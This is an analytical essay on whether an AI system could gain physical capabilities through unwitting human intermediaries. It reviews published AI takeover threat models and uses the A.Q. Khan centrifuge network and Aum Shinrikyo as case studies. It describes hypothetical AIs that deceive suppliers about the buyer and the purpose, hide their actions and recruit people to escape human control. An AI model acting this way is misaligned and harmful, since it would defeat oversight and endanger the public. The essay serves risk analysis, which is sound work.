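# How an AI system could acquire physical capabilities through human intermediaries

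## The claim that AI needs willing humans

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that can plan, calculate and send messages but cannot pick up a box. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* pointed out that language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot access the physical world on their own. To have something bought, built or moved, such a system needs either machines it can control over a network or people who will do the work.

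People in ordinary commerce often do work without knowing who it is for or what its purpose is. A machine shop will make parts for a customer it knows only by email, and a courier will carry a sealed parcel without asking what is in it. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or a payment card, can now place such orders and hire staff. The principal is the person, organisation or AI system whose aim the work serves. An intermediary is a person or company that acts between the principal and the physical result, and an unwitting intermediary does not know the real purpose, the real principal, or both.

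People who debate the dangers of advanced AI disagree about how much protection this dependence gives. Part of the disagreement comes from running together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The embodiment claim: an AI system without robots needs human bodies to act physically.
- The willingness claim: those humans must knowingly cooperate.
- The safeguard claim: because those humans can refuse, or can notice that something is wrong, society can depend on them to stop a dangerous project.

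The embodiment claim is mostly about robotics, so historical cases are little help in judging it. They are more relevant to the willingness and safeguard claims, because people have often worked for principals they could not see. The safeguard claim could be true even if the willingness claim is false. If deceived suppliers usually saw through the deception, or if banks and customs officers detected it, people would still be a good barrier even though nobody had asked for their informed consent.

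### RAND's four conditions

A team at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, took up the question in its most extreme form in 2025. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, asked whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They left aside whether an AI system would try and asked only whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, gave general readers the result in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

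According to Vermeer, an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as an objective and to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical manufacturing infrastructure. It would also need to persuade people to help and hide its actions long enough to succeed. Finally, it would need to keep operating without human support, because extinction would require further action after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that an AI system lacking any of the four would fail, though Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

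RAND's full report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, words the condition about people differently, as the ability to "persuade or deceive humans to take actions and avoid detection", according to the list printed in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The addition of "deceive" matters because people who have been deceived, unlike those who have been persuaded, don't know even roughly what they are joining. The RAND analysts accept the embodiment claim, except in a future where generally capable robots are available, but they do not commit themselves to the willingness claim.

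Extinction is also an unusually demanding aim. In these scenarios, an AI system would have to manage without human maintainers only because they would be dead. A principal who wants a workshop, or a stock of some restricted material, can keep depending on people indefinitely. The RAND team did not ask whether an AI system could obtain such things, so its list is poor evidence that one could not.

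Critics of the RAND report made the related objection that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength to end resistance, and an AI system that had done the same would then have as long as it liked to do anything else. The critics also thought that the report put too much weight on the need for robots, since an AI system might hire people or otherwise convince them to do the physical work. They granted that all of this was speculative and that no calculation would settle it. The claim about hiring is less speculative than the rest, because human principals have tried hiring others for such work.

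### Is the lack of a body a weak barrier?

*If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) discusses how an AI system could kill everyone when it is "just a disembodied intelligence trapped in a computer". Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. The system they describe is a superintelligence, which surpasses every human at almost every mental task, and they expect it to win any conflict with humanity easily.

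The institute explains this confidence in its statement *The Problem*. Chess programs already beat every human player, and the institute argues that a smarter opponent would be even harder to outmanoeuvre in real life, which offers many more possible moves than a chessboard. People could anticipate a hundred lines of attack and still miss most of the possible ones. On this view, a shortage of willing humans would hardly matter, because other routes would remain open. The argument is difficult to test because it relies on options that, by the institute's own account, people cannot list.

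Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he says one of the most common objections he hears is the question of how AIs can be dangerous without bodies. In reply, he imagines an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more. Using an earlier estimate of computing costs, he reckons that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. Those copies could earn money, operate machines remotely and recruit human allies. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation with only an internet connection, and thinks we would be right to worry about such people.

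Karnofsky describes the humans who might help an AI as "unwitting, or allied", which contradicts the claim that AI needs willing humans. But he offers no evidence about how much help someone can get from people who don't know who they are working for.

Another argument is that an AI system would not need to recruit humans. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, describes the route to catastrophe he considers most likely. In this scenario, before anything bad happens, businesses have already given AI systems the work of designing and running warehouses, factories and data centres, and operating robots, in the normal course of trade. RAND has published a similar warning about robotics, raising the possibility that "millions of proliferated robots are a software update away" from giving hostile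 AI a body.

Widespread and capable robots would make the embodiment claim false and much of the argument about intermediaries obsolete, but robots have not reached that point. In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee agree that manufacturers are producing humanoid robots. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, puts the number at thousands or tens of thousands and says that they are not very useful yet. She suspects that the robots' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, points to hands that lack the touch and precision of human ones, and to machines that break down too often to be worth their cost.

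### The sceptics' answer: slow, costly and visible

Lee has also given one of the more concrete defences of the safeguard claim, in a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. He was responding to Karnofsky's suggestion that AI systems could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, Lee argued, an AI system would need a permit for a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. It would also need skilled workers, who would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. A remote site would first need its own ports and airports, and a sudden stream of deliveries to an empty island would attract attention.

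Lee accepted that many small workshops might stay hidden and accumulate small arms, but he did not think they could supply a global war. His safeguard therefore depends on size, because more people see a larger project and more of them have a reason to ask questions. This argument is persuasive for an army but much less reassuring about a project that fits inside one rented building.

One of Lee's readers objected with the example of a large online retailer's warehouse, where workers take items off shelves and pack them as the software directs. The workers would not know if the software began to serve someone else. "The AI doesn't need an army of loyal human co-conspirators," the reader wrote. Lee called the example a good one but could not see how disruption on that scale would amount to taking over the world. Both can be right, because the warehouse is a counterexample to the willingness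 claim, while Lee was defending the safeguard claim for very large undertakings.

Some people who expect AI to speed up industry enormously also support the argument that physical work is slow. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* discusses the possibility of very fast growth driven by AI and robots, but says some kinds of technological progress may have to wait for the physical infrastructure that experiments require. Lee's example is a company whose sidewalk robots delivered lunches at a Virginia university. Six years ago they worked well enough that he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere.

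The need for practical skill is a further obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories might take decades. Much of what those workers know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI system could do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Neither reply applies to an AI system that has to get the work done through hired people today, although it could hire people who already have the skill.

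Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, defends the safeguard more conditionally. The article reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which includes a long story about an AI system that slips past one obstacle after another. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could make every obstacle in the story harder to get past. For example, AI companies and laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read an AI system's messages for signs of malice. On this account, the protection comes from precautions that somebody has to take, not from the AI system's lack of a body alone.

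### How many people, and how willing?

Cotra and Lee debated self-sufficient AI, which Cotra defines as AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to maintain themselves and grow in number without human labour. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years, with a median guess of fifty years. They agree that AI currently depends enormously on people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems could not keep running without tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute this.

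Cotra then describes a weaker milestone, in which a thousand people sustain AI systems through unskilled physical labour, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI can direct them. Lee can imagine such an arrangement a decade or more before full self-sufficiency "if you had willing human bodies", but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people because the jobs are so widely scattered. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. He also hopes that the people would not put up with it. Cotra thinks the number matters because, once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

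The people in this exchange are willing, coerced or rebellious, and all of them know that they are taking orders from an AI. Most people in a supply chain are in a different position. The miner in Chile does his job without knowing who will use the copper, and he has neither agreed to the final purpose nor been forced into it.

### What an intermediary can know

"Willing" is ambiguous here. A person can be willing to do a task without being willing to serve its purpose, and a market transaction requires only willingness to do the task. A harmless example can illustrate four states of knowledge the person could be in. A machine shop receives an order for five hundred corkscrews of a patented design. The real customer is a rival of the patent holder that has no licence and intends to sell the copies.

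- The shop's owner is a knowing accomplice if she understands all this and takes the job anyway.
- She is wilfully blind if she recognises the corkscrew, suspects that there is no licence, and avoids asking because the answer might cost her the order.
- She is deceived about the purpose if the rival gives its real name but tells her that the corkscrews are samples for testing and will never go on sale.
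- She is deceived about the principal if she knows that the corkscrews are for sale but believes that the patent holder ordered them.

The owner can be deceived about the purpose and the principal at once. The courier who collects the boxes usually knows neither, and nobody has to lie to him, because couriers do not expect an explanation. With an AI principal, the owner might also know the customer's name and the use of the goods but not that software placed the order, a possibility the corkscrew case does not need.

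These states matter because different things would make the owner stop. A knowing accomplice already has all the information, so only conscience, fear or a reward for reporting can stop her. A wilfully blind owner has the warning in front of her and a financial reason not to look into it, which is why courts in many countries treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge. If she is deceived about the purpose, the order itself may reveal it, because five hundred is a strange number of test samples. If she is deceived about the principal, a phone call to the patent holder would expose the lie. The same call would not help if the rival had given its real name and lied only about the use.

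The claim that AI needs willing humans is true only if every useful intermediary is a knowing accomplice. Wilfully blind people are an awkward case for this claim, because they cooperate while choosing not to find out what they are helping with.

### The vocabulary of hidden buying

The corkscrew order had one customer and one supplier, but orders for sensitive goods often involve more parties. A broker arranges purchases between buyers and sellers who may never meet. Brokers are a normal part of trade, and a broker may know the true buyer or only the next broker in the chain. A front company uses its ordinary business to hide the real buyer. For example, a kitchenware wholesaler might sell pans but also place orders for someone else. A shell company exists on paper and has little or no business of its own. Many shell companies are lawful, but they make it harder to find the beneficial owner,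 the human who ultimately owns or controls a company.

The goods at issue are often dual-use goods, such as some pumps, chemicals and machine tools, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Governments often control their sale. Because the same pump can serve a food factory or a weapons programme, the decision to allow a sale depends heavily on the end user, the person or body that finally uses the goods. Brokers and front companies are useful to a hidden principal because they can order goods that someone else will use.

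Know-your-customer rules require a seller or bank to establish who the customer is and what the transaction is for. Sellers also look for red flags, which are features of an order that should make them ask questions before shipping, such as goods that the customer's business has no apparent use for. Legislators who impose duties like these are not relying on suppliers to become suspicious unprompted, whereas the strongest form of the safeguard claim assumes that suppliers will.

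### What a historical case can prove

One well-documented case is enough to refute the willingness claim as a general rule. If the staff of the Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts did not know what the parts were for, then people can do such work without knowingly cooperating. But a single case cannot establish how often this happens. The safeguard claim is about how reliable people are, so one failure does not refute it either.

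To judge reliability, we would want to know how many hidden buyers tried and how many failed. The historical record cannot give those numbers because it mostly contains cases in which someone caught the buyer. Suppose that out of a hundred attempts, suppliers quietly turn away twenty, investigators expose thirty, and fifty succeed undetected. The public record then contains only the thirty exposed cases, although half of the attempts succeeded. If suppliers instead turn away sixty, investigators still expose thirty, and ten succeed, the public record is the same, although ninety attempts failed.

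The record is therefore missing failed attempts as well as successful ones. It leaves out buyers who were never caught, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, and sales managers who found an enquiry odd and never answered it, which makes the safeguards look weaker. Nobody can tell from the known cases alone which omission is larger. Covert tests, in which investigators pose as buyers and record every refusal, avoid much of this problem, but only for the sellers and goods they try.

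The safeguard may have failed even in a case that was exposed. If the police arrest a broker two years after the goods arrived, the case is recorded as a detection, but no intermediary stopped the delivery. Exposure by a supplier who became suspicious is evidence for the safeguard claim, but exposure by a defector from the principal's own organisation is not, because an AI principal might have no such organisation.

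Human principals differ from AI systems in other ways too. They could meet a supplier over dinner, draw on decades-old friendships, open a bank account in their own name, or inspect parts in a workshop. A success that depended on any of these is weak evidence of what software could do by email. But a human buyer can handle only so many correspondences at once, a limit the AI copies Karnofsky describes would not have.

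The evidence is usually weakest on what an intermediary knew. A supplier under investigation has every reason to deny knowledge, and prosecutors have good grounds to doubt him. Letters, invoices and the goods themselves sometimes show what he knew. Where they do not, a supplier who says he was deceived may have been wilfully blind, so his word is poor evidence against the claim that AI needs willing humans.

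## The Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts

Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, ran a small machine shop in Shah Alam, on the outskirts of Kuala Lumpur. In 2002 and 2003 its workers made parts for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for reactors or weapons. The parts were for Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme, though SCOPE's managers later said they had not known this. Their claim can be checked against a Malaysian police investigation of the factory, a Swiss court's conviction of the consultant who had helped to run it, and American officials' assessment of what two executives knew.

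### How the order reached SCOPE

The order came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the scientist widely seen as the father of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In the 1970s Khan recruited foreign suppliers to equip Pakistan's own centrifuge programme. He and his associates later used the same contacts to sell centrifuges, and the means of making them, to other countries. Khan's first major sale was to Iran in 1987, according to *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, a 2005 paper by Albright and Hinderstein, who then worked at a Washington institute that tracks nuclear programmes.

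Libya, the most ambitious customer, wanted a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges that could produce enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the plant needed about one million parts. The network divided the work among roughly half a dozen key workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and SCOPE's share was 15 per cent of the parts. SCOPE therefore had two hidden principals: Khan, who was selling the plant, and the Libyan government, which was the end user.

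Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, connected them to the factory. The fullest account of his role is the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), which relies heavily on what Tahir told the police. He took over his family's trading company in 1985 and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. In 1994 or 1995, he said, Khan asked him to ship two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. The Iranians paid about US$3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases. In 1997 Tahir accompanied Khan to a meeting in Istanbul where Libyan representatives asked for centrifuges.

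Tahir married a Malaysian in 1998 and became a permanent resident. In 2001, after dropping a plan to make the parts in Turkey, he offered SCOPE work that he presented as legitimate, making components for the petroleum and gas industry. This fit the company's business, since its parent, the Scomi Group, served that industry. According to the Taipei Times (2004), the contract was worth US$3.4 million, and Malaysian police said SCOPE built the Shah Alam factory to fill the order.

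The company said its customer was Gulf Technical Industries, a trading firm in Dubai. Scomi executives told the Taipei Times (2004) that Tahir had said he represented this firm, and that they had never heard of SMB Computers, Tahir's own company. President George W. Bush had just described SMB Computers as a front for Khan's business, in a speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute. On this account, Khan was at least two steps removed from the factory.

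SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. Its parent company said they went to Gulf Technical Industries, but the Malaysian police found that all four had gone to a different firm, Aryash Trading Company. A delivery note from August 2002 did name Gulf Technical Industries, but those goods went to another Dubai address. Buyers often have goods delivered to someone else, so a shipping clerk might not have found this suspicious, but it was one of the few irregularities that someone at SCOPE could have noticed without knowing anything about centrifuges.

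### What the staff could see

The factory had about 30 permanent staff. Its manager, Che Lokman Che Omar, told reporters that 15 Malaysian contractors did the work for Dubai and left when the contract ended.

The person who understood the work was Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom SCOPE hired as a full-time technical consultant in April 2002 on Tahir's recommendation. Tinner's father had dealt with Khan for decades. Tinner imported and set up machines, advised on production and collected his drawings as soon as the workers finished each part. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him. Many of them told the police that he erased the technical drawings on the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disc and his own personnel file.

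These details look suspicious now, but most would not have stood out in a machine shop at the time. Customers guard their designs, and a contractor who makes parts to a drawing seldom expects to keep it. The removal of a personnel file is much harder to explain, but it happened two months after the last consignment left.

It is unclear whether the workers could have recognised the parts themselves. The police showed photographs of the seized goods to specialists at Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute. The specialists found it difficult to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, because other industries could use them. The licensing board added that nobody could be sure what the parts were for without seeing a significant portion of the assembly. Che Lokman called them "just normal parts" and said that he had made many more difficult ones. But American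 and European officials told reporters that the parts were highly sophisticated and had few uses other than enrichment.

Neither side published an analysis that would settle the matter. The two views are also partly compatible, because a part that reveals little by itself can reveal much more when seen with the other thirteen. SCOPE had made all fourteen types from the drawings, so it had more information than specialists looking at photographs. But the only person it had with nuclear training was the consultant who was deceiving it. The machinists fit the description of unwitting intermediaries well. They had a plausible purpose for the parts, a customer's name and a specialist who answered their questions, and the later American accusations concerned two executives, not the workforce.

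### What the managers knew

The company's explanations do not quite match. Its spokeswoman, Rohaida Ali Badaruddin, told reporters in February 2004 that Gulf Technical Industries never said what the parts were for and that SCOPE never asked. But in Energy News Bulletin's *Scomi sullied Libyan nuclear scandal*, she said the company had understood that they were for the oil and gas industry. Both statements could be true if Tahir described the purpose informally and the contract left it out, but by either account nobody at SCOPE checked.

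Four months after the seizure, Rohaida told international reporters at the factory that SCOPE did not look into its clients' backgrounds or ask how its products would be used. It relied on a contract clause that indemnified it against illegal activity. She said the company would have no reason to turn down a similar order. The case is hard to call a failure of the supplier's safeguards, because SCOPE had none and saw no need for any.

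The police concluded that Tahir and Tinner had misled SCOPE and that its management did not know the parts were for centrifuges. When Italian officials opened the containers, the parts were still in wooden boxes marked with SCOPE's logo. This gives the conclusion some support, because a company would be unlikely to put its logo on goods it knew to be contraband.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the police's conclusion. SCOPE's majority shareholder was a son of the Malaysian prime minister. According to OODA Loop (2004), Tahir had been a director of an investment company that his wife owned with the prime minister's son and another businessman until shortly before the scandal. The police also spent much of their report arguing that Malaysia had broken no rules and that others had exaggerated the factory's importance. None of this makes their finding false, but they were defending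 their country while investigating a politically sensitive company.

John Bolton, then a senior US State Department official, appeared to accept SCOPE's explanation in February 2004, according to Dawn's *N-trading*. But the department's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2009) lists, among others, Shah Hakim Shahnazim Zain, the Scomi Group's chief executive, and Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban, SCOPE's general manager. The department had determined that they contributed "materially and with requisite knowledge" to a country's effort to acquire nuclear material or weapons. It published no evidence for this, and it did not sanction SCOPE or the Scomi Group.

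In July 2011 the US State Department's *Lifting of Sanctions on Person Associated With the A.Q. Khan Nuclear Procurement* (2011) withdrew the measures against Shah Hakim, again without explanation. This did not necessarily exonerate him. The department's *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request To Terminate Sanctions* (2019) ended the measures against Tahir with equally little explanation, but still described him as a "key middleman" in the network.

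Two further allegations are also inconclusive. Malaysian media reported that Tahir said the company's leaders had known where the parts were going, but he had sued them for damages in 2009, which gave him a motive to say so. Malaysiakini's *Japan's nuclear trail leads to Malaysia* relayed Japanese reports that SCOPE bought a precision measuring instrument in Japan in late 2001 and that nuclear inspectors later found it in Libya. If the reports are right, the instrument passed through the company as well as finished parts, but they do not establish who sent the instrument on or whether a manager approved it.

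No court tested these claims, because nobody prosecuted the directors or staff of either company. The public evidence doesn't show whether the managers were deceived, wilfully blind or complicit. The case against the willingness claim therefore depends on the machinists, whose ignorance is much better supported than that of the people who signed the contract.

### Suppliers who knew

Other members of the network did not have to be deceived. According to Malaysian police, some suppliers had no idea what their goods were for, but a mostly European group who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s probably knew.

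In September 2004, South African police raided a factory outside Johannesburg. They found parts of a two-storey steel processing system for the Libyan plant, packed in 11 freight containers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Johan Meyer, whose company Tradefin Engineering made equipment for the network, admitted to prosecutors that he had known the equipment was for uranium enrichment, Albright and Hinderstein report.

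Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich pleaded guilty in Switzerland in 2012. Albright and Rietz, who attended the hearing, report in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that the family admitted knowing by 1998 or 1999 that they were helping Libya build nuclear weapons. The judges presented evidence that Tahir had paid the family 22.5 million Swiss francs, several times the value of SCOPE's contract, although the payment covered goods as well as their services. The court approved a plea bargain that sentenced Urs to 50 months and Marco to 41, according to Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail*. Neither brother went back to prison because both had already spent enough time in detention, and Friedrich received a two-year suspended sentence.

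How much these people knew seems to have depended partly on what they were making. SCOPE produced stationary parts, and the Malaysian police noted that it had neither the ability nor the knowledge to make the rotating ones. Tradefin was building the system that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and removes it, which its builders could hardly have mistaken for oilfield equipment. Khan's network could buy parts from people who did not know what they were for, but it used people who did know for the harder and more recognisable work. Even they could not make everything, and Tradefin tried to make the rotors and failed.

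These suppliers did not refuse even when they knew the purpose. Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key people. The Swiss judges asked why the Tinners had not gone to the authorities years earlier and found the answers unconvincing. The claim that AI needs willing humans is reassuring only if such people are hard to find, and Khan found them in several countries.

### What exposed the network

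Foreign intelligence services found the network, and suppliers' doubts are not known to have helped them. The CIA had been tracking Khan since the late 1990s, according to Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb*, and Albright and Hinderstein say American intelligence had at least partly penetrated his operations by 2000. According to CNN (2004), Bush said the breakthrough came when American intelligence tracked a shipment from the Malaysian factory.

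The shipment travelled from Dubai on a German-owned cargo ship, the BBC China. On 4 October 2003, in an operation arranged by the CIA and Britain's MI6, Italian officials searched the ship at the port of Taranto and removed five containers. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*, the parts came from SCOPE's fourth and last consignment, so three earlier consignments had already left the factory without anyone stopping them. CIA and MI6 officers informed the Malaysian police on 10 November, about three months after SCOPE finished the job.

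Despite good intelligence, the searchers missed many centrifuge parts from Turkey on the same ship, and these went on to Libya. Tahir told the police that two weeks later he arranged another delivery to Libya, of electrical equipment, and that it arrived without trouble. The centrifuge parts did no harm, because Libya gave up its weapons programme and handed over what it had bought.

The intelligence services may have had help from inside the factory. Urs Tinner told Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the CIA about the shipment (Jordans and Keaten, 2012, *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring*). Swiss prosecutors had evidence that the Tinners were cooperating with American officials by June 2003 and said they had altered the parts so that the centrifuges would not work properly. In a contract from that month, a CIA front company promised the family one million dollars.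 Some press reports date Urs's cooperation to 2000 or 2001, but his father's testimony pointed to 2003.

How much the Tinners contributed is uncertain, because they refused to give the court details. The judges thought they had acted mainly out of fear of the consequences and a need for money while Tahir was slow to pay. Still, if Urs Tinner did give the shipment away, the leak came from one of the few people in the factory who knew what it was making. The machinists could not have informed on the project because they didn't know about it. Deceiving workers therefore removes potential informers as well as people who might refuse the work, but an AI system that had to tell a specialist what the work was for would be vulnerable in the same way as Khan.

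The seizure came after more than two decades of illicit trade. The authorities had warnings for about ten years before they acted decisively. Western agencies suspected Pakistani help for Iran's centrifuge programme by the early 1990s, and in the mid-1990s weapons inspectors learned that Khan had offered his services to Iraq. Albright and Hinderstein blame the delay partly on successive Pakistani governments, which denied everything and blocked investigations, and partly on the United States, which too often put other priorities first.

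### How far the comparison goes

Khan had advantages that an AI system would find hard to reproduce. He had run a state laboratory, and some of the first machines he sold to Iran had been retired from Pakistan's own programme. Albright and Rietz believe that he dealt with Libya and Iran without his government's authority, and they doubt his later claim that he had only followed orders. Even if they are right, Pakistan had given him his expertise and reputation, and it later shielded him from investigators. His Libyan customer was also a government, with the money to order a million parts.

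He also had knowledge that few people possess. Albright and Hinderstein consider his collection of centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals the key to the network's success. They worried in 2005 that the collection would outlast him, because digital files are easy to copy and hide. Such designs could in principle be as useful to an AI system as to a person. The network also put Urs Tinner in the factory for about eighteen months, presumably because drawings were not enough and someone had to set up the machines and correct the machinists' mistakes. Even with this help, Libya would have needed another four or five years to assemble its plant.

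Khan's network also relied on personal relationships. Khan had known Friedrich Tinner since the 1970s, and some of the middlemen had met Khan when he lived in the Netherlands. A Malaysian official said that Khan had attended Tahir's wedding. Tahir had family and business ties in Malaysia and visited the factory several times. Khan's standing did not always win trust. When he made his offer to Iraq in 1990, Iraqi officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample first. An AI system would presumably meet at least as much suspicion from a knowing supplier, and it would have no reputation to help overcome it.

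SCOPE's workers needed no relationship with Khan, and Che Lokman could not recall him ever coming to the factory. The workers needed drawings, materials, wages and a believable customer, and software can supply some of these by email. But the arrangement depended on two intermediaries, Tahir and Tinner, who both knew what the parts were for. The case is therefore good evidence that a hidden principal can get skilled people to do work without knowing its purpose, but it gives little reason to think the principal could do so without a few trusted intermediaries.

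### The response, and later networks

Malaysian investigators found that SCOPE had broken no law. Malaysia had no legal controls on the parts and did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. But workshops in South Africa and Turkey, which were members, also supplied Khan.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which obliges every member state to criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state actors and to maintain effective export controls. The United States had first proposed it in September 2003, a month before the seizure, but the Khan revelations added to the pressure. The resolution was intended to strengthen export law in countries like Malaysia, which had capable factories but weak controls. Albright and Hinderstein expected governments to apply it unevenly, since many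 would need considerable help to write and enforce the necessary laws.

Under the American-led Proliferation Security Initiative, governments instead cooperate to stop weapons-related cargo in transit. Albright and Hinderstein credit the initiative with the BBC China seizure but also use the seizure to illustrate its weakness. The initiative had no budget of its own and depended on intelligence, which is why the Turkish parts got through. They add that early publicity about the seizure may have prompted some members of the network to destroy evidence.

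In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group also decided that its members should adopt "catch-all" controls. These allow a government to block the export of an item that isn't on any control list if it might be meant for a nuclear weapons programme.

Even with a catch-all law in force, a Malaysian official could have refused permission to export SCOPE's parts only if he had some reason for suspicion. The country's nuclear specialists could not identify the parts with confidence even after the seizure, and told the police that one had to know about the secret network first. An inspector who looked only at the goods would probably have let them pass. Looking into the customer in Dubai might have given him more reason for suspicion.

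The authorities broke up Khan's own organisation, but few of its members were punished severely. Khan confessed in 2004, received a conditional pardon and spent several years under house arrest. Malaysia arrested Tahir in May 2004, Dawn reported, and held him for four years under a security law without charging him. In January 2009 the US State Department said in its *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* that it believed the network was no longer operating, but it urged governments to watch for former associates and imitators.

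*United States Sanctions on Pakistan* (Nayan, 2025) argues that such claims of dismantlement were overstated or an oversight. Its evidence is the American sanctions imposed in December 2024 on a Pakistani state organisation, the National Development Complex, and three private companies in Karachi for their part in ballistic missile proliferation. Nayan was writing for an Indian defence institute, which has its own reasons to stress Pakistan's misconduct. The sanctions also concern missiles, not centrifuges, so they do not show that Khan's associates are active again. But if the American findings are right, private companies were still helping a Pakistani weapons programme to obtain technology two decades after the BBC China docked at Taranto.

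## Aum Shinrikyo, which could buy more than it could use

Unlike Khan's best-known customers, which were governments, Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group with no state behind it. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological and chemical weapons, and on 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The group is the strongest case for the view that buying things is not the hard part of such a project, because it could afford almost anything on sale and its weapons still fell far short of what its leaders wanted.

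Much of the detail comes from people who took part. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, drew on interviews with the group's former leaders and letters from them. According to Fox News, Japanese authorities gave Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues rare access to senior members in a Tokyo prison, starting in 2008. Bleek, a scholar of weapons proliferation who worked on the early stages of the study, says in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned these members in any detail about the biological programme before, because investigators were more interested in the chemical weapons that had caused casualties. The prisoners, some of them on death row, were describing events from about fifteen years earlier, so their accounts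 call for some caution.

### Money, scientists and noodle shops

The principal was Shoko Asahara, who founded a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and turned it into an apocalyptic movement with about 10,000 members in Japan. He organised it into ministries, like a government. His construction minister, Kiyohide Hayakawa, was responsible for acquiring land, technology and military hardware.

The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites a Japanese government estimate that Aum had more than 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. Members who wanted to advance had to hand over everything they owned. The group also sold religious training and Asahara's bath water, and it ran a computer retailer, noodle restaurants, boxed-lunch shops, a fitness club and a babysitting firm. It had a tea plantation in Sri Lanka and a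 trading agent in Taiwan.

Companies like these let the group buy goods as an ordinary business. Japanese newspapers, citing the police, reported that the group had paid foreign companies more than $400 million in three years, including about $300 million to one Taiwanese firm for computers and parts. The figure shows how freely the group could trade, but it is poor evidence about weapons because the group also ran a computer retail business.

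The group also bought rifles and a surplus military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, and it planned to make as many as 1,000 rifles itself. It equipped its main chemical weapons plant with goods bought over the counter and disguised the building as a shrine.

Aum also had scientists. The Senate subcommittee lists physicists, an organic chemist, a cardiac specialist and a former researcher at Japan's space agency among the group's recruits. Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist who led the sarin work, reportedly joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. Aum's science ministry alone had more than 300 members.

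Few of these people needed to know the whole plan. The Senate staff believed that tens of thousands of members were innocent devotees and that only the inner circle understood what the group was. Bleek thinks that ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing it. Asahara could use unwitting people for production, as Khan did, but he relied on about a dozen committed members of the inner circle to carry out the attacks and assassinations.

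The group also could not, or would not, buy some things. Its members broke into a Mitsubishi factory and a laser laboratory at the electronics company NEC to steal technical information. They also decided not to order dangerous organisms from the collections that supply legitimate laboratories, presumably because investigators could have traced the order. Bleek considers obtaining a harmful organism the greatest hurdle to bioterrorism, and he thinks the group probably never got one. So a restriction on supply helped limit the group, even though nobody had to refuse a sale.

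### Why the weapons fell short

The biological programme apparently harmed nobody. The group released material in and around Tokyo in 1990 and again in 1993, and several members accidentally exposed themselves to it without falling ill. Bleek argues that even with a harmful organism, the group would probably have failed at one of several later stages.

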